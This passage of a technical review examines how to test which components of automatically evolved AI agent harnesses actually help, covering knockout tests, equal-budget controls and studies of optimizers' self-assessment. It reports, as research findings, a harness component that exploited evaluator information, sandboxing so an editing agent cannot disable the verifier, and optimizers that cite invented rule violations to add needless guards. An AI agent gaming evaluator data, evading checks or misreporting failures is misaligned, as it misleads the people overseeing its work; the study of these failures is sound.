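One attempt with the seed harness scored 68.2% in the first experiment and 67.6% in the second. Harness evolution without tests therefore did no better than the unchanged seed harness.

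For the experiment with tests, Wang and colleagues also report a pass@1 of 82.0% for parallel sampling and 69.7% for harness evolution. These figures aren't comparable, because the tests had already picked the best of five attempts for parallel sampling, while the evolved harness had a single attempt. The fair comparison is 82.0% for parallel sampling against 79.0% for harness evolution. Nearly all of that gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, where harness evolution was 9.5 points behind. With GPT-5.4, it was 2.2 points ahead.

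The comparison therefore shows that most of the improvement within five attempts doesn't require a better harness, but not that harness evolution is much worse than sampling. The single-attempt score, which measures the harness itself, rose by only 2.1 points, and that gain was measured on the same tasks that guided the search.

Wang and colleagues then searched on 45 tasks, chose a harness using 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The seed and the evolved harness both averaged 63.2%. This is evidence against a large gain, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a modest one. With a within-task variance of 0.08 and two runs per model, the average difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a true gain of five points is compatible with this result. The search was also small, using 225 rollouts compared to 1,780 in Lin and colleagues' search. However, doubling the number of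 rounds with Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help, as the evolved harness scored 63.0% and the seed 63.3%.

Yonatan Gideoni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Simple Baselines Are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026). In their agent-design experiments, hand-designed harnesses that take a majority vote did best. They think the searches selected weaker designs because scores on small datasets were noisy. A majority vote is therefore a sensible minimum comparison for any discovered harness that makes several calls or attempts.

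### A knockout at equal token cost

The same idea works for a single component. If the full agent uses $c$ tokens per task on average, the experimenter removes component $i$ and lets the reduced agent use $c$ tokens too. With $S_c(A_{-i})$ as the reduced agent's score at that budget, the ordinary knockout effect splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_i = \bigl[S(A) - S_c(A_{-i})\bigr] + \bigl[S_c(A_{-i}) - S(A_{-i})\bigr].$$

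The first bracket is the component's contribution at a fixed cost, and the second is what the same tokens could buy without it.

Suppose an agent with a checking step uses 90,000 tokens per task and solves 60 of 100 tasks. Without the step, it uses 60,000 tokens per task and solves 54. If it can use the 30,000 tokens saved for longer attempts, it solves 58. The extra computation would then account for four of the six additional tasks, and the way the checking step uses it would account for the other two.

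The answer depends on how the reduced agent spends the tokens. It could have a higher step limit, a higher reasoning setting or more attempts. The experimenter should try more than one of these, because a wasteful choice makes the component look better. Results can also differ between models, as they did on the CREATE benchmark, where the harness that Meta-Harness evolved makes 20 model calls per question. Giving the seed harness the same amount of computation reproduced 49% of the gain with Claude Haiku 4.5, but with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the seed harness did better than the evolved one.

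If the reduced agent makes several attempts, it also needs a realistic way to choose between them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, five parallel attempts raised the score by 14.4 points when the benchmark's tests were used to select the answer, but by only 4.1 when the model selected it. An agent in real use rarely has the hidden tests, so using them in the control overstates what extra computation alone can achieve. This may affect one of HDA's results on SWE-bench Verified. The evolved harness made 1.44 times as many calls as the seed, and Ding and colleagues compensated by giving the seed three chances to pass the tests instead of two.

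A knockout that measures only the score can make a component that saves tokens look useless. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness of Lin and colleagues used about 461,000 tokens per task, 12% fewer than the seed's 526,000, with almost the same success rate. Removing whatever produces this saving might not lower the score. To account for the saving, a test can limit the agent without the component to the number of tokens the full agent uses. Even without that test, a knockout table should list tokens next to scores.

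### Information that the agent shouldn't have

A knockout would rank a component as valuable even if the component works by using information from the evaluator, as one candidate in Zhou and colleagues' experiments did. Running the full agent in an environment that provides only the information available in real use tests for this. If the score falls to that of the agent without the component, the component's entire gain came from the evaluator's information.

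Restricting the search makes such cases less likely. In Lin and colleagues' system, the agent that edits the harness can write only inside the harness folder, so it can't disable the verifier or raise the model's reasoning setting. But limits on writing don't necessarily stop a harness from reading something it shouldn't. *HarnessOpt-Bench* describes a stricter setup in which a trusted environment keeps the test tasks out of reach throughout the search, meters the agent's resource use, and saves each candidate version for later inspection.

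Someone has to trace where each component gets its information even when the test tasks are hidden, because a component that reads the evaluator's data can do so on new tasks too.

### The case for evolved harnesses

An equal-budget comparison on one set of tasks leaves out the extra attempts that repeated sampling needs for every new task. A search is run only once, and the harness it finds can then be used without extra attempts. With five attempts per task instead of one, the extra attempts would use as many rollouts after 445 tasks as Lin and colleagues' whole search. A team with thousands of similar tasks could therefore prefer a modest improvement in the harness, provided it holds on new tasks.

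Some improvements carry over to tasks outside the search. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, the evolved harness gained 16 of the 48 search tasks, and extra computation explained only one of them. The harness catches a general failure to parse the model's commands, and it also beat the seed on held-out tasks. A smaller Qwen model gained 13 search tasks. Three of these depended on a warning about large patches whose limits were fitted to the search tasks, and three more depended on extra computation. The other seven came from edits such as a message telling the model when a command has changed nothing. The harnesses of Tian and colleagues and the MapGPT edits of Zhou and colleagues also gained on held-out tasks.

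Long games may offer more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench, where a plain shell is already enough for most tasks the models can solve. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover, Wang and colleagues compared a fixed harness with one the agent could revise during play. With the revisable harness, the score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. When the agent could revise only its memory, the scores were 59.3 and 25.9, so more than half of each gain required new tools and skills.

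Both versions had a limit of 2,000 game actions, but reasoning and running tools didn't count towards it. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent ran self-written tools about 132 times per game, so the two versions probably didn't use equal numbers of tokens. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, each version had 12 hours. Scores rose less there, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. In all of these games, the agent adapted its harness to one game at a time, so the results are stronger evidence for adapting a harness during a long task than for reusing it elsewhere.

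### Repeating the knockout with another model

A component can pass every test so far and still help only one model. Tian and colleagues ran nine searches on DeepPlanning with eight models. Five searches gained between 0.05 and 0.14, although the smallest gain was within its noise. Three models whose delivered plans scored 0.13 to 0.17 under the seed harness gained nothing measurable. Gemma 4 12B, which already delivered nearly all its plans, gained 0.019, also within the noise. Each search produced its own harness, so these results don't compare the same components. But they suggest that harness edits help most when a model can write a decent plan but often fails to deliver one.

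Lin and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they moved one finished harness to other models without changing it:

| Model on Terminal-Bench 2 | Seed | Finished harness | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | +10.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | +6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 36.5% | 41.6% | +5.1 |

The gain was 2.3 points with GPT-5.4 at both its medium and highest reasoning settings. If the harness made no difference, all five gains would be positive only about 3% of the time. This is good evidence that the harness's benefit doesn't depend on the model used in the search.

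The five comparisons are much weaker evidence for Lin and colleagues' further conclusion that the components contain general engineering experience, because they all use the same 89 tasks that guided the search. Advice fitted to a task can help any model with that task. For example, one of the 12 lessons in the memory file concerns cancelling queued work, and Terminal-Bench has a task about cancelling asynchronous jobs. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search didn't use, the gain was only 0.4 points. Noise could hide a true gain of a few points, but the result gives little support for transfer to new tasks.

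To show that a component is generally useful, the experimenter should change both the model and the tasks. The simplest design repeats the knockout on held-out tasks with a model from another family. Comparing the two drops in score requires more rollouts than measuring either drop alone, because the comparison combines four noisy scores, as an interaction does.

If removing the component lowers the score with the first model but not with the second, the second model's rollouts without the component can help explain why. If the second model rarely makes the mistake that the component corrects, the component may still be worth keeping for weaker models. If it often makes the mistake and the component doesn't help, the search probably fitted the component to the first model's behavior.

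## Can the search work out which of its own edits helped?

Knockout tests take place after a search ends, but the search has to evaluate its edits while it runs. In each round, it selects which edits to keep and what to try next based on which earlier edits seem to have helped. If it attributes an improvement to the wrong edit, later rounds refine that edit instead of the one that worked. The useless edit also stays in the harness, where later components may depend on it.

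### Predictions that the next round tests

In the search that Lin and colleagues designed, the editing agent lists the tasks that each edit should fix and those it might break. It must also record the evidence of failure and its probable cause. After the next rollouts, the program judges each edit by comparing these lists with the tasks whose results changed. It reverts the edits that failed and adds the verdicts to the evidence for the next round. After a failure, the agent has instructions to try a different kind of component, such as a tool instead of a prompt rule.

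Lin and colleagues measured the accuracy of these predictions over nine rounds. Precision is the share of predicted changes that happened, and recall is the share of actual changes that the agent had predicted.

| Prediction | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits will fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits will break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

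If the random guesses name as many tasks as the agent did, these figures imply that about six tasks improved and five got worse in an average round. The agent named about nine tasks as likely to improve, and roughly three of them did. It named about five as at risk of getting worse, and one of them did roughly every other round.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent aims its edits at real problems but can't foresee the damage they do. Its fivefold advantage over random guessing overstates how well it aims, because the guesses appear to be drawn from all 89 tasks. Only a failed task can be fixed, and a harness that scores between 70% and 77% fails the equivalent of 20 to 27 tasks. Guessing among those would give a precision of roughly 20% to 30%, not far below the agent's 33.7%.

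Many of the changes may also be due to chance. When Liu and Han reran unchanged coding agents, a median of 13% of outcomes changed. At that rate, about 12 of 89 tasks would change, close to the 11 that changed per round here. The comparison is rough because their tasks were harder and each run had one rollout per task. But a task that the agent solves half the time can easily look fixed after an edit that had no effect.

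The poor predictions of damage weaken the check. Each edit is judged by the tasks on its own lists, so when a task breaks that wasn't predicted to, the failure doesn't count against any particular edit. Recall was 11.1%, so this applies to almost nine in ten of the tasks that got worse.

### Why the check can't separate edits from the same round

Suppose one round adds a shell time limit and a prompt rule about reading error messages. The agent predicts that the time limit will fix tasks 1 and 2 and that the rule will fix task 3. All three tasks improve, so the check confirms both edits. But the time limit may have fixed all three tasks while the rule did nothing.

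Every rollout in that round contained both edits. If $p_x(H)$ is the chance that harness $H$ solves task $x$, the two rounds give an estimate of only one difference:

$$p_x(H + e_1 + e_2) - p_x(H) = a_1 + a_2 + I_{12},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the separate effects of the edits on that task and $I_{12}$ is their interaction. Many different combinations of these three numbers fit the same result. The agent's prediction picks one of them, and the new rollouts can't show whether it picked correctly.

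Reverting an edit also doesn't show whether it helped. The reversal removes the edit, as a knockout would, but the agent makes new edits before the harness runs again, so the next score reflects the reversal and the new edits together.

To separate the effects of two edits, the search needs rollouts that contain one without the other. It could use its two rollouts per task to test each edit alone once. This requires no extra rollouts, but the difference between the edits' scores would have a standard error of about 4.2 points, and the search would have no score for the two edits together.

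### What optimizers know about their own edits

Zhou and colleagues compared the searches' assessments of their own edits with the results of add-one tests the researchers ran later. In the MapGPT agents from AFlow and KDLoop, one edit accounted for most of the gain, but neither search had identified it. The optimizers could read a full record of every episode, but they often relied on total scores alone.

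The experimenters also planted a fault in VoxPoser, an agent that controls a robot arm, which removed some of the planner's log entries without affecting the score. ADAS and AFlow never reported the missing entries, and KDLoop reported them only late in the search. One fault in one agent is too little evidence to rank the three searches, but it shows that an optimizer with access to logs may not use them.

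A search that can't determine why an edit worked may keep trying similar ones. On average, ADAS made 60% of its edits to a single aspect of the agent, such as its prompts or its observations. The figure was 43% for AFlow and 38% for KDLoop, which keeps a record of the aspects it has already explored. On MapGPT, ADAS reached the same score, 47.69%, in six iterations.

*Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) tests optimizers' knowledge more directly. People first checked 15 searches, which produced 150 harness versions, for bad edits. They found them in 44.8% to 48.2% of steps, depending on the optimizer. Examples include duplicate tools, values copied from a single task, and a recommendation in memory for a tool that didn't exist. The final harness still contained 94.4% of the errors outside the prompt. Each kind of task had one annotator, and the judgements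 weren't based on measured drops in score, so some of these errors may have been harmless.

The researchers then showed each model pairs of harnesses from before and after its own edits, and asked whether each edit had improved the agent. GPT-5.2 was right 54.9% of the time, Qwen3.6-Plus 50.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 33.4%. Guessing would be right about half the time. The test may have been unfair, because each version ran on only four tasks during these searches. If those runs were used to determine whether an edit had helped, many of the answers marked correct were due to luck.

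In the main test, priority ranking, an optimizer receives a harness and its history and ranks four parts (prompt, tools, memory and workflow) by how much an update to each would help. To establish the correct order, three coding agents each wrote one update for each part. The researchers measured how each of the 12 updates changed the success rate and kept 182 cases in which the three agents' results broadly agreed.

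The test covered twelve combinations of optimizer software and model. The best one ranked the right part first in 30.5% of cases, and the twelve averaged 24.7%. Random guessing would score 25%. The reported fractions imply about 140 cases in this comparison, and with that many, the best of twelve random guessers would score about 31%. The results therefore give no sign that any of the optimizers could identify which part to change.

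The researchers are more optimistic about the test because optimizers that ranked better also improved agents more in full searches, with a correlation of 0.60. But with only twelve points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.87. Ranking costs $64, compared with $524 for running the searches, but it may be a poor substitute.

Another experiment in the same paper is more relevant to knockouts. Three optimizers tried to repair 100 flawed harnesses, with and without being told which part was flawed, and people judged the repairs.

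| Optimizer | Repaired without the location | Repaired with the location |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 5% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 18% | 35% |

The optimizers could often fix flaws that they couldn't find on their own. A knockout can help find them, because if the score rises when a component is removed, that suggests the component is the problem.

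Fitted formulas don't predict the value of an edit well either. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) measured the success rates of 96 edited agents in each run. They fitted a linear formula to predict each agent's success rate from its parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarize the edit's text. On edits left out of the fit, predicted and measured success had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34.

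Choosing edits by this score still helped. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the final agent scored 2.8 points higher than when the search used only the parent's success rate (95% interval 0.7 to 5.0). A weak prediction can be good enough for choosing what to try next, but it is much too weak for identifying which component improved the agent. Most of each run's evaluations, 6,144 of 8,496, went to measuring the 96 agents.

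### Phantom guardrails

An optimizer can also report that it fixed a failure that never happened. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the group that compared harness evolution with repeated attempts) describes a test in which the optimizer should make no edit. The optimizer reads records of a simple board game that label every move as legal. It can then switch on any of four guards, including one that blocks "special-rule violations", which never occur in these records.

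In some records, a player happens to choose the same square several times, which no rule forbids. Five models each read such records 12 times. In 15 of the 60 runs, the model switched on the guard and cited a nonexistent violation, typically of a supposed rule against repeating a move or playing on an occupied square. This never happened in 60 runs with records that lacked the pattern. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the rate depends heavily on the model.

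Each of three changes eliminated the invented failures. One replaced the repeated square with patterns that don't resemble a familiar rule (0 of 180 runs). Another added a statement that the labels covered every rule of the game (0 of 60). The third removed the assumption of failure from the instructions, which had described the games as "failing" (0 of 60). In a design search, the optimizer's instructions usually do state that there are failures to fix.

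Wang and colleagues then ran the optimizers for four rounds in a loop that could add guards but never remove them. They tried three rules for accepting a guard. The records in the last two rows also contained some real failures.

| Rule for accepting new guards | Runs with the phantom guard after four rounds |
|---|---|
| The score must not fall | 11 of 60 |
| The score must rise | 2 of 60 |
| Each guard must stop a failure that the program can confirm | 0 of 60 |

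In the two cases under the middle rule, the phantom guard was in the same group as useful guards, whose gain was enough for the whole group to pass. The strictest rule rejected the phantom guard and still accepted both useful guards in every run.

Such a phantom guard does nothing, so a knockout would correctly show no effect, and a log would show that the guard never acted. The experiment used an artificial game with a fixed menu of edits, so its rates may not apply to real searches. On a benchmark such as Terminal-Bench, the task failures are real, but an optimizer can still invent a cause for them. The check that Lin and colleagues use would miss an invented cause if the predicted tasks improved for some other reason.

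Wrong attribution can also lead an optimizer to delete good components. In a related test, models that saw an accurate record of what each component contributed removed the useless ones 94% of the time. When the record wrongly listed a useful component as worthless, they removed it 96% of the time. The models followed the record without checking it, so giving them an inaccurate record may be worse than giving them no record.

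### Pruning while the search runs

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that tries to delete unproductive components as it runs. The search limits the number of edits that a candidate harness may combine, starting at three or four and falling to one by the final rounds. This makes the later results much easier to interpret, because in earlier rounds all edits in a candidate share its score.

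After scoring a candidate, the search records the change in score under each kind of component that the candidate edited, such as memory or tools. For each kind $\ell$, it then finds the best change in the last $n$ rounds, where $n$ is four or five:

$$g_t(\ell) = \max\{\Delta S_i : \ell_i = \ell,\; t - t_i \le n\}.$$

If $g_t(\ell)$ isn't positive, the search instructs its optimizer to delete unproductive components of that kind. The resulting candidate must pass the same scoring as any other. If deletion is its only edit, scoring it amounts to a knockout test during the search.

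The rule, however, is a poor guide to what a component contributes, because it measures the effect of recent edits, not of removal. Suppose a memory file helped in round 2 and every later attempt to improve it failed. The rule would target the file for deletion even if the agent depends on it. A useless component avoids being targeted if just one edit to it scores well by luck. If four candidates edit it, each with an even chance of a positive change, it avoids being targeted 94% of the time.

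Scoring the deletion catches some of these mistakes, but the scores are also noisy. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the search accepts a score up to 1.7 points below the best so far. With two rollouts per task, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3.0 points. The search can therefore easily accept a damaging deletion or reject a harmless one.

Xia and colleagues compared their search with an unrestricted version. They ran both searches on 120 legal tasks, then tested the final harnesses on three benchmarks of other office work.

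| Harness | Score on search tasks | Mean score on other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Unrestricted search | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The restricted search improved less on the tasks it searched on, but it produced a cheaper harness that did better on other tasks. Pruning may have contributed, but RRSI also rejects edits that are specific to the benchmark or add too much cost for their gain. Xia and colleagues removed these restrictions only in groups, so the benefit of pruning alone is unknown.

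### What the tests would cost

Knockouts would give a search better information than any of these methods, but they need more rollouts. Lin and colleagues' search took 1,780 rollouts over ten rounds. If a finished harness has ten components, testing it with each one removed in turn, at the same two rollouts per task, would take another 1,780. Scoring the full agent again would add 178, so the tests would roughly double the total.

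Even then, each measured drop would have a standard error of about 3.0 points. The tests would reliably detect only drops of more than 8 points, which is more than the whole harness gained. Detecting a 5-point drop takes six rollouts per task, or 5,874 rollouts for ten components and the full agent, over three times as many as the search used.

Knockouts add proportionally fewer rollouts to a longer search. On coding tasks, RRSI runs for 20 rounds with two candidates in each, which takes up to 7,120 rollouts. Ten knockouts with two rollouts per task would add about a quarter to that total.

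The timing of the tests matters as well as their number. The table assumes a ten-round search that adds one component per round, with two rollouts per task and a new score for the full agent each time.

| Components tested | Harnesses scored | Rollouts | Cost relative to the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, after every round | 65 | 11,570 | 6.5 |
| All, after rounds 5 and 10 | 17 | 3,026 | 1.7 |
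| Only those added since the last test, after rounds 5 and 10 | 12 | 2,136 | 1.2 |
| All, at the end | 11 | 1,958 | 1.1 |
| The three largest, at the end | 4 | 712 | 0.4 |

Testing at the end is best for deciding what to keep in the finished agent, but it comes too late to guide the search. A test after round 5 can identify a useless component before others build on it, and can show the optimizer which component is doing harm. A final test is still necessary because the earlier results may not hold in round 10, since later edits can make an earlier component redundant or essential.

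Automatic deletion at the halfway point would be risky. With a standard error of 3.0 points, a component that is truly worth 3 points has about a 16% chance of showing no drop. The search should retest components that show no drop, preferably as a group, before deleting them.

Testing only large components requires the fewest tests, but code size is a poor measure of importance. The elevation edit in AFlow was small but accounted for most of AFlow's gain on MapGPT. Counting how many tasks each component acted on in the logs is a better way to choose which to test. A component that never acted probably needs no separate test.

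The logs can also reduce the number of rollouts each test needs. If a component acts on only 20 of the 89 tasks, the experimenter can run the knockout on just those 20, with 40 rollouts instead of 178. The standard error of the component's effect on the overall score also falls, from 3.0 points to about 1.4, because the other 69 tasks no longer add noise. The list of tasks should come from earlier rollouts, not from the ones used to measure the drop. This shortcut doesn't work for prompt text, or for a tool whose description appears in every prompt, because those can affect tasks even when the component never visibly acts.
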